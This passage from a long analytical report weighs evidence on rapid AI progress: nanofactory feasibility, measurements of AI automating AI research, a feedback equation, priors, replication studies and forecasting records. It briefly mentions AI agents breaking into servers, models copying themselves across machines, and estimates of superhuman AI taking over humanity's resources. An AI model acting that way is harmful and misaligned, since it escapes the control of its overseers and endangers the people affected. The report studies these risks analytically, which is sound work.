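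People who know the same experiments therefore disagree widely. In the comments on titotal's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that a diamond nanofactory is possible in principle, while titotal gave 0 to 10%. They were much closer on the broader question. Kokotajlo gave a 95% chance that a nanofactory of some material is possible, and titotal gave the same chance that something self-copying could outperform bacteria.

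Kokotajlo also put the chance of our seeing some very powerful nanofactory at 50%, but the chance that it would be diamond at only 5%. Both men said they were guessing, but the low prior for diamond, the most famous illustration of the wider argument, came from someone who takes that argument seriously.

### Routes that nobody has listed

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers need only one design to work. The many flying machines that failed before 1903 didn't show that flight was impossible. A mind much better than ours might find a route that avoids all five steps. AI agents have already done something similar on a small scale, when those that could break into servers no longer needed the identity documents that testers had thought essential.

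This is a good reason not to treat the trouble with diamond as a refutation of the wider claim. But the same argument applies to everything that physics allows, so it can't show whether a superintelligence could achieve any particular one of those things in five years or five hundred. And if ten wasted months in Nottingham are only weak evidence against the wider claim because other routes exist, then the few carbon atoms placed on silicon in Ottawa are also only weak evidence for it.

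Much of the disagreement about speed is about how far thinking can replace experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares believe nanotechnology is mostly a cognitive challenge and testing needn't take long. titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck, because somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong, and an automated laboratory would itself take years to build. Kokotajlo thinks a million superintelligences with willing human helpers could build one in a year or two.

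The carbon-placing experiments are a small example of why theory alone may not be enough. As the tool pulls away, either its own bond to the carbon breaks or the carbon's new bond to the silicon does. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond to the silicon is only about 1% weaker, which suggests the tool should tend to take the carbon back. In the experiments, it nearly always left the carbon behind. A fuller simulation of the movement reproduces this result. On bare silicon, however, the same tool left carbon only about half the time, and Cowie and colleagues concluded that preparing the site matters as much as choosing the tool.

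Yudkowsky's scenario can't be tested end to end, because he expects nobody to survive the first AI capable of it. Evidence would have to come from separate steps, such as building on diamond, or a protein machine that places atoms where its designers intended. A more direct test of whether thinking can replace experiments would be to give AI systems the plans for the next hundred mechanosynthesis experiments and ask them to predict the outcomes before anyone runs them. If the systems did no better than the company's own chemists, that would support titotal's claim of a bottleneck. Estimates of how long the unknown steps would take should become much shorter if the systems were right nearly every time.

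## AI research that speeds itself up

Many forecasts of very rapid AI progress depend on the claim that AI systems will improve AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without further human input. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but the term can also mean something weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Progress might still slow down with such a system, if each successor took longer to develop than the last. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached even this point, but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

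Unlike the parts of a diamond nanomachine, many parts of an automated research laboratory already exist, and AI companies measure how well they work. There is no precedent for a technology that keeps speeding up its own development without added people and money. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, but chip companies kept adding engineers and money throughout.

### Measurements from inside the companies

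By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. The company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That doesn't mean they were doing eight times as much research, since some of the code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September. The measure grades research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or at AL3, where AI does large portions of a task under close direction,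 and none was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. If the models overstate AI's role by about the same proportion each time, 26% is too high, but the steep rise since February is still real. Anthropic promised in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

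OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the success rate of agents working unaided had risen between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that fails most day-long tasks when working alone can still be useful as an intern, because a person supervises its work, but it is a long way from being able to run a research programme.

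Success rates also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) includes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, so part of the rise could come from a different mix of tasks. OpenAI's specialists also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models, although one credited an agent with suggesting important ones.

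OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, the agents raise each person's output by a factor of about 1.7. That is much less than the agents' hours would suggest. By October they were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, so eight hours of agent work would be worth roughly an eighth of a person's day. This estimate relies on staff impressions, but it measures how useful the agents are, which counts of code and hours do not.

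### Research without a supervisor

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment from July 2026 in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended research. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, so that agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

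R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the human reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents easily read the literature, set up the hardware and ran hundreds of experiments. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day, often after trying them on poor data, and stopped with more than half the money unspent. Many of the faults the human reviewers found were already listed in the agents' own automated reviews, and the agents had mostly responded by adding caveats.

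Two rejections are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 78%. Leading conferences also reject most human papers, and if they reject three-quarters, two human papers chosen at random would both be rejected 56% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The logs are therefore better evidence than the scores. An agent that abandons a promising idea after a day and never returns to it has a specific weakness in judgement, which more computing power wouldn't obviously fix.

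Agents do better when they can measure their success with a number, although people still have an advantage on larger budgets. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run, which would pay for a gain of about 4% by people. Claude Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models made no real progress. METR considers the human cost very uncertain. The comparison may also overstate people's advantage, because the agents started from a version that contestants had already improved dozens of times, and the next gain would probably have cost people more than the average one.

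According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but many were not very original. The contestants METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so agents could still help by testing ordinary ideas cheaply.

*A-Evolve-Training*, by Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon, describes a system that comes closer to a complete loop. Over several weeks and four rounds, it improved a 30-billion-parameter model by proposing changes, launching training runs, reading the results and deciding what to keep, with no human involved. The model scored 0.86 in a public reasoning contest, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

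The Amazon system shows that the cycle can run unattended once people supply a goal and a way to score it. The loop would sustain itself only if the improved model were also better at running the next round, which a reasoning score doesn't measure.

### A simple feedback equation

Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the research work, and each time AI ability doubles, it does that share twice as fast. People do the rest at a constant speed. Suppose also that each doubling requires *h* times as much work as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then after *k* doublings the next one takes

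*T* × *h*ᵏ × [(1 − *f*) + *f*/2ᵏ]

The bracket is a form of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as the limit. As *k* grows, *f*/2ᵏ shrinks towards zero, but 1 − *f* stays the same and *h*ᵏ keeps growing. Progress must therefore slow down eventually, unless AI does all the work or improvements stop getting harder. With invented values of 12 months for *T* and 1.5 for *h*, except where the table gives another value, the doublings take this many months:

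| Share of work done by AI | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | 91.1 |
| 80% | 12 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| 95% | 12 | 9.5 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 100% | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 100%, with *h* = 2.5 | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 | 36.6 |

Automating 80% of the work helps a lot, but progress stops accelerating by the third doubling. With 95% automated, it accelerates until the fifth. With full automation, each doubling takes *h*/2 times as long as the last, so progress keeps accelerating only if *h* is below 2, and slows from the start if *h* is above 2.

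The share of the work that AI does can change, and people who expect a self-sustaining loop expect it to rise. For acceleration to continue with *h* at 1.5, the share left to people has to fall by more than a third with every doubling. Starting from 20%, it would have to be below 3% after five doublings.

The remaining work may be hard to remove. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that OpenAI has cautioned that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast it can run experiments. Waiting for an experiment counts in the equation as work that AI does not speed up.

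### Whether the pace has changed

If AI research had already started to speed itself up, new models should eventually improve faster. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it. The Russian report also mentions OpenAI's internal version of the index, which shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure.

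The index did speed up earlier, by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies were then starting to build reasoning models and to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research nearly two years later, so a new training method is a much better explanation than AI research speeding itself up.

Steady progress doesn't show that AI contributes nothing, though. In the 80% row of the table, the first four doublings take nearly the same time, but without AI the fourth would have taken more than three years. METR (2026) points out that isolating AI's contribution also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and from extra computing power. The index would also be slow to reveal a loop, because the effect is visible only after a model exists.

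Anthropic's own assessments found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The company estimated that such a doubling would take about ten times as much help from AI as its staff were getting. That help was roughly fourfold, so the estimate implies a speed-up of about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough.

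Amdahl's law makes Anthropic's two figures hard to reconcile. If half of the work can't go any faster, a fortyfold speed-up of staff on the rest would not quite double the overall pace, but a fourfold speed-up would already have raised it by 60%. Either Anthropic was closer to doubling its pace than its estimate suggests, or the real gain to its staff was much less than fourfold.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration. More recent evidence suggests a larger speed-up, though not necessarily a self-sustaining loop. From August to October, METR worked inside Anthropic, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaïa, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October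 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly through the help it gave researchers, but would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

If the summary is accurate, AI is probably already speeding up AI research. The same evidence is much weaker support for a self-sustaining loop, because a speed-up that will level off looks almost the same at first. In the table, the second doubling takes 10.8 months with 80% automation and 9 months with full automation, a difference too small to detect with an estimate as uncertain as METR's. The fourth doubling takes 12.2 months with 80% automation and 5.1 months with full automation, which would be easy to distinguish.

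### A prior from seventy years without success

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to set a prior on achieving a goal that people have pursued for decades without success. He called such priors semi-informative because they use only the general nature of the goal and the record of failure, and ignore how promising the latest systems look. He applied them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can.

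The analyst chooses when serious attempts began, what counts as one attempt, and the probability *p*₁ that the first attempt would have succeeded. After *n* failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

1 / (1/*p*₁ + *n*)

Each failure lowers the chance a little. Setting *p*₁ to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, but it would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year. Davidson instead looked at four reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a *p*₁ of about 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

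If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, a 1 in 300 chance of success on the first attempt implies a 4% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Davidson also counted attempts by growth in research effort or computing power, which puts more of them in recent years. His overall central estimate was about 8%.

The method can also give a prior for a self-sustaining research loop, if we accept that such a loop is the same kind of goal. After 70 years without one, the chance of a loop in the next ten years is 10/(1/*p*₁ + 79).

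| Chance on the first attempt | Chance of a loop within ten years | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 17 |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 107 |

Starting the count in 2023 instead of 1956 raises the middle figure only to 3.2%. The estimate depends almost entirely on *p*₁, which comes from the choice of reference class.

The prior leaves out current systems, so we can update it on the companies' measurements without counting them twice. If those measurements are ten times as likely when a loop will start within ten years as when it won't, the middle prior rises from 2.6% to 21%. The ratio of ten is a guess. One reason to keep it fairly low is that a loop and a temporary speed-up look similar in their early stages.

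### One reference class from near zero to 50%

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* addresses a different question, what superhuman AI might do once it exists. It uses reference classes to estimate the chance that such AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it might come to control. One class is the arrival of a species far more intelligent than those before it. The estimates of the share of resources that such a species takes over range from 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹, effectively zero, to 50%. The high figures come from measures such as how much land people use, and the lowest probably come from Freitas-Groff's adjustments for humans being exceptional.

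The weighted arithmetic mean of these figures is 5.99%. The weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root, is 0.0141%, about 425 times smaller. They differ so much because an arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest values, while a single tiny value can pull a geometric mean almost to zero. The two extremes alone have an arithmetic mean of 25% and a geometric mean of about 0.0006%. The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who thinks any of the figures might be correct, because even a modest chance of a 50% share adds a lot to the expected share.

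Some of the other averages contain errors. In several rows the geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic mean, which is impossible with the same values and weights. For the share of the economy that AI might automate, the arithmetic mean is given as 30.5%, which is below the smallest value, 34.3%. These mistakes don't change the ranges, but they are a reason to recalculate the averages before relying on them.

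Major inventions are the closest of his classes to a claim about research. He estimates a 1.25% to 17.8% chance that a major invention is transformative, depending on which inventions he counts. Reaching 50% confidence requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 79 if we start from the lower figure, and less than 5 if we start from the higher one.

The same history can give different base rates. No invention has yet caused human extinction, but Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that a threatening invention will cause it run from 0.61% to 6.33%. The difference seems to depend on whether he counts single inventions or broad categories. His formula adds half an extinction and half a non-extinction to the record, so 81 cases without an extinction give 0.61%, and about seven give ten times that.

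Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with the reference class it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least shows which classes someone has to rely on to get a high or low number. He also offers his priors as a starting point, not a final estimate.

### The dispute over the outside view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the experiment with unpublished papers, think such numbers can't justify public policy. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with comparable past cases or a reliable theory. They find neither for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves personal judgements that vary enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100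 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A track record could not easily show who is right, either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart under a common scoring rule would take around 100 million forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are weaker against a claim about the speed of research. On most of the priors above, the probability that such a claim comes true within ten years is not tiny, and people will be able to see whether it did. Until then, anyone can score forecasters each year on the next value of the capabilities index. The feedback equation is also a theory of sorts, although its numbers are uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. Their demand for justification still applies to burdensome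 measures, such as restricting open models, but it applies much less to requiring companies to publish measurements like OpenAI's, a rule OpenAI itself supports.

Forecasters take the outside view when they start from the record of similar cases and set aside the details of the one at hand. Daniel Kokotajlo objects in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people now also use the term for several other things, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he wants people to name the specific method they are using. One reviewer replied that a loosely used term can still be worth keeping, and Kokotajlo accepted that a milder version of his advice would be sensible.

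His advice to name the method is useful here, because "on the outside view, a research loop is unlikely" could mean Davidson's 2.6% or just a feeling that the idea is strange. But naming the method may not settle the matter. Trend extrapolation suggests that agents will soon do most one-day tasks unaided when applied to OpenAI's success rates, but suggests no acceleration when applied to the capabilities index. The feedback equation explains how both trends could continue together for a while.

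David Manheim, a superforecaster, argues that a reference class always depends on a model of the world. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), he asks how long North Korea's leader will live. A demographer would compare him with other men his age, and a political scientist with other dictators. Manheim therefore recommends consulting several models. When a reader asked how to weight the resulting classes, he answered that weights were better than nothing but a causal model mattered more.

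For the research loop, the feedback equation can serve as that causal model. There are no past self-sustaining loops to compare it with, but there are comparable cases for two of the equation's terms. Many fields have records of how much more effort each improvement took than the last, which bears on *h*. Many industries also have records of how long the last few per cent of a job took to automate, which bears on *f*. These records could mislead, since AI research may differ from other fields, but they contain real cases that people can count. This seems a better use of reference classes than averaging outcomes for megafauna and major inventions.

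CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends reporting ignorance separately from probability. In its example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Only one side certainly has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling one is 1/6. Only two sides certainly don't, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between the numbers closes as you see more sides. (Goldstein and Sastry use plausibility for something else, whether a system can do a task even once.)

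For illustration, an analyst might decide that 3% of the weight directly supports a research loop within ten years, 27% counts against it, and 70% is ignorance. Belief would then be 3% and Plausibility 73%, which is enough for some decisions. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would avert is worthwhile whatever the missing evidence turns out to be, and one that costs 80% is not.

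The two numbers aren't enough to decide whether to take a precaution that costs 20% of the loss, so somebody has to choose a single probability or pay for better measurements first. CSET's method also works better for a die, which has a known number of sides, than for a research loop, where nobody knows how much evidence is still missing. The 70% is therefore about as subjective as any prior.

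## How often claims about AI abilities hold up

There are no past research loops to count, but researchers have checked more ordinary claims by retesting old findings about language models, rerunning published experiments, looking for sudden jumps in older technologies and scoring forecasts. Each of these efforts gives a base rate for one kind of claim, but each sample has a bias that matters when applying the rate elsewhere.

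### Failures that newer models stop making

Claims that models can't do something soon go out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They repeated each original set-up, fitted a trend to the size of the effect across the models, and compared the trend's value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

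For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. On a simple reading of the rule, that finding expires once the fitted rate drops to 11%. Recent models rarely invent citations, although some still do.

Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. Even if these were a random sample, the true share of expired findings could be anywhere from about 31% to 58%.

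Most of the expired findings were failures, such as miscounting letters, missing a fact in the middle of a long text or abandoning a correct answer when challenged. This is to be expected, because a published failure gives developers something to fix, and general improvement removes many failures that nobody targeted. Researchers also tend to publish a failure when it is striking, so it has more room to shrink than to grow. Preferences face less pressure of this kind. The three findings that grew stronger were that models favour their own writing when judging, praise whatever the user seems to prefer, and pick "random" numbers unevenly.

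Some failures do last, such as trouble combining two facts to answer a question and trouble following instructions that arrive over several messages. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Philippe Laban's team spread a task over several messages, newer models lost 33% of their performance, compared with 39% for older ones. About 85% of the original effect remained. This matters for dangerous tasks because an agent breaking into a network also has to keep track of information that arrives piece by piece.

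The 44% is a base rate for claims of inability, so it can't be used to discount a claim that a model has done something. A genuine success remains a success whatever later models do. The 44% also mixes findings of very different ages. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a Nature report, the findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, so the newest had less than a year to become outdated and the oldest had nearly four.

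Nobody has peer-reviewed the study. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, thinks months of review would probably have made its results stale. One record in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, was accepted only three days before publication, yet the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old. The audit also distinguishes capability rankings, which a single new release can overturn, from findings on topics such as students' trust, which may stay informative for much longer.

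A finding that no longer holds for the newest models can still describe what people encounter. The newest models invent fewer references, but Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told Nature that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

### Published successes, rerun

Claims of success have a different weakness, because outsiders often can't reproduce them. In July 2026, SAI, co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, reported an attempt to rerun the most prominent papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference chose 168 of its 23,918 submissions, about 0.7%, for oral presentation. SAI downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper's claims, according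 to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press account.

Of the 105 reruns SAI completed, only 34 reproduced more than 40% of the paper's claims, and only 8 reproduced more than 80%. (Huxiu reports 104 papers with public code and does not explain why there was one more rerun.) SAI could not rerun roughly 60 other papers because they had no public code.

Many of the failures had practical causes, including code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions and, for four papers, models that their providers had since withdrawn. Excluding experiments that did not run, stopped early or needed better hardware raises the median share of claims reproduced from 28–30% to 42–50%, so practical obstacles explain only part of the shortfall.

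SAI also found errors that better record-keeping would not have fixed. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another reported scores from a judge model that appeared nowhere in the paper's code.

A second, much larger effort produced a somewhat higher rate. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day event at which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 accepted papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, fully reproduced results in 12% (266 papers), and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a rerun is a fairly noisy test.

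The figure of 8 in 105 is too low to use as the chance that a new success claim is true. Suppose that half of true claims fail a rerun because of missing files and similar problems, and that 95% of false claims fail. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and lowers a prior of 80% only to 68%. Papers at the ICML event also averaged 16 claims each, and one wrong number in a secondary table is enough to keep a paper from being fully reproduced.

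These rates apply better to claims about performance than to claims that something is possible. A method's lead of two percentage points over its rival depends on exact settings, which are easy to lose. A working exploit or a copied model that answers requests is much easier to check, but the percentages reported with such demonstrations deserve about as much doubt as the numbers in a conference paper.

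### Sudden jumps in older technologies

A third kind of claim is that an ability will arrive suddenly, without earlier systems coming close. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), looked for such jumps in 38 trends, including ship size, the speed of transatlantic messages and the power of explosives.

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump came 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years large.

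Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of at least 10 years, and 15 had a large one. In 12 trends (32%), at least one large jump also departed clearly from the earlier trend. Grace (2020), who wrote up the results, used her own judgement to decide which departures were clear. She considered much of the data somewhat unreliable but expected the broad outlines to be correct.

The 32% is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts (2019) set out to find cases of sudden progress. It started from around ninety suggestions, many of them answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, so it was drawing on technologies that people remember as breakthroughs. Several were less sudden than their reputation suggests. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the 2012 program that drew many researchers to neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of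 the trend in image recognition.

The result also depends on the measure and the expected growth curve. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the expected trend in energy per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows 11 separate jumps relative to linear or exponential growth, but none relative to hyperbolic growth.

The ten-year threshold suits slow technologies better than AI. If an ability doubles every six months, a ten-year jump means 20 doublings, or a millionfold improvement. Even Claude Opus 4.6's leap in copying a model to other machines put it only about three years ahead of the pace set by the previous two Claude models. A laboratory could therefore be badly surprised by an advance that AI Impacts would not count as a jump.

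AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions another limit of its measure, which leaves out progress from zero to a first positive value because the jump would be infinitely large. This would exclude the first diamond nanomachine. The study is therefore much more useful for judging how smoothly an existing ability will improve than for judging whether an entirely new one will appear.

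### Where forecasters were too slow

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. The answers to 38 of its 172 questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had given low probabilities to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
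|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all followed from language models improving faster than expected. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated that trend, but weaker evidence that experts are better than superforecasters at forecasting AI.

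The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat a rule that assumes nothing changes or a rule that assumes the current trend continues. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

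An earlier review for Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other indicators, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic effects. The reviewer doubted that some of those indicators had much to do with AI. The biology forecasts fit the pattern, since forecasters expected progress on the written virology test to come later than it did and overestimated the result of the laboratory trial. A forecast that a model will fail a well-defined test in the near future is therefore suspect, while a forecast of rapid practical effects may be too high.

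The tournament's results also don't show whose long-term warnings to trust, because participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

### No count of dangerous AI abilities

None of these samples consists of claims about dangerous AI capabilities. AI Impacts included nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, but as technologies whose progress could be measured. Queen and Zou's findings about jailbreaks concern weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

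Estimating a base rate requires many similar claims with public outcomes. Claims about dangerous abilities are few and recent, and they often involve details that the developer can't safely publish. Testing them properly is also expensive. SAI estimated a median cost of about $8,900 to rerun an ICML paper, while the laboratory trial of AI help for novices cost about 200 times as much. If a developer responds to a warning by restricting the model, nobody learns whether the harm would have occurred.

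This could bias a borrowed rate in either direction. Claims that AI can't do a dangerous task may hold up longer, because developers fix letter-counting when users complain about it, but no responsible developer trains a model to spread across other people's servers. However, self-copying depends on skills that developers are working hard to improve, such as programming and recovering from errors, so models may gain it as a by-product.

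### A prior for "no model can do X"

Suppose X is a six-step task that no model has yet completed from start to finish, and someone asks whether one will within 15 months.

Queen and Zou's 44% is the share of the 50 findings that had expired by September 2026, however long each had lasted. According to UA.News, the expired findings lasted about 16 months on average. If roughly half of them expired within 16 months, that is about 22% of all 50. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, so the same assumption gives about 28% for that group.

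These figures are probably too low, because one success by one model is enough to refute "no model can do X". Where a reported failure has only weakened, some model may already have succeeded. Queen and Zou report that most of their findings had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months, which puts the chance of refutation nearer 50%. But a six-step task is harder than most of the prompts they used. A reasonable starting point is a 40% chance that the claim has been refuted and a 60% chance that it still holds.

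Suppose testers have already seen models pass each of the six steps separately. Nobody has measured how strongly this suggests that the inability claim will be proved wrong within 15 months. If testers had seen this for 75% of the inability claims that were proved wrong in that time and 25% of those that weren't, the likelihood ratio would be 3.

| Starting rate | Claim falls within 15 months | Claim still true | Still true if all the parts already work |
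|---|---|---|---|
| All findings, expired only | 22% | 78% | 54% |
| Reasoning findings, expired only | 28% | 72% | 46% |
| Chosen starting point | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| Expired or weakened | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Accounting for the working parts changes the answer in the chosen row from "probably still true" to "probably not". In the first row, the odds remain slightly better than even, so the choice of rate still matters.

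Whether a ratio of 3 is right also depends on where the attempts fail. If a model succeeds at each of six independent steps 80% of the time, it should complete X on 26% of attempts, and ten failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. If testers see ten failures in a row, the model may be failing at a handover between steps, which a better scaffold could fix. But if it lacks a skill that none of the component tests measured, the ratio should be closer to 1.

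If AI can't yet do any part of a task, only a sudden leap in ability would refute the claim that AI cannot do the task. AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points in the trends it studied were large, clear jumps. That figure can serve as a prior for such a leap, but only a very rough one, because the study excluded first-ever achievements.

If somebody then announces that a model has done X, the evidence needed for 90% confidence depends on the prior. When all the parts already worked, the prior is 67% and the required likelihood ratio is 4.5, which a test with a false-alarm rate of about 22% could provide. A prior of 40% requires a ratio of 13.5, or a false-alarm rate of about 7%. A prior of 1.4% requires a ratio of about 630, or a false-alarm rate below 0.16%.

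## How safety frameworks decide what must be shown

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out in advance what they must find in a model before they add safeguards, delay its release or stop work on it. A framework works much like a prior and a required likelihood ratio, but seldom gives a number for either. Companies and regulators instead use phrases such as "plausible", "cannot rule out" and "similarly safe", so their decisions depend much on how they interpret these phrases.

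### Which risks get tests

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means that thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Net new means that nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. (Smaller harms count in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.)

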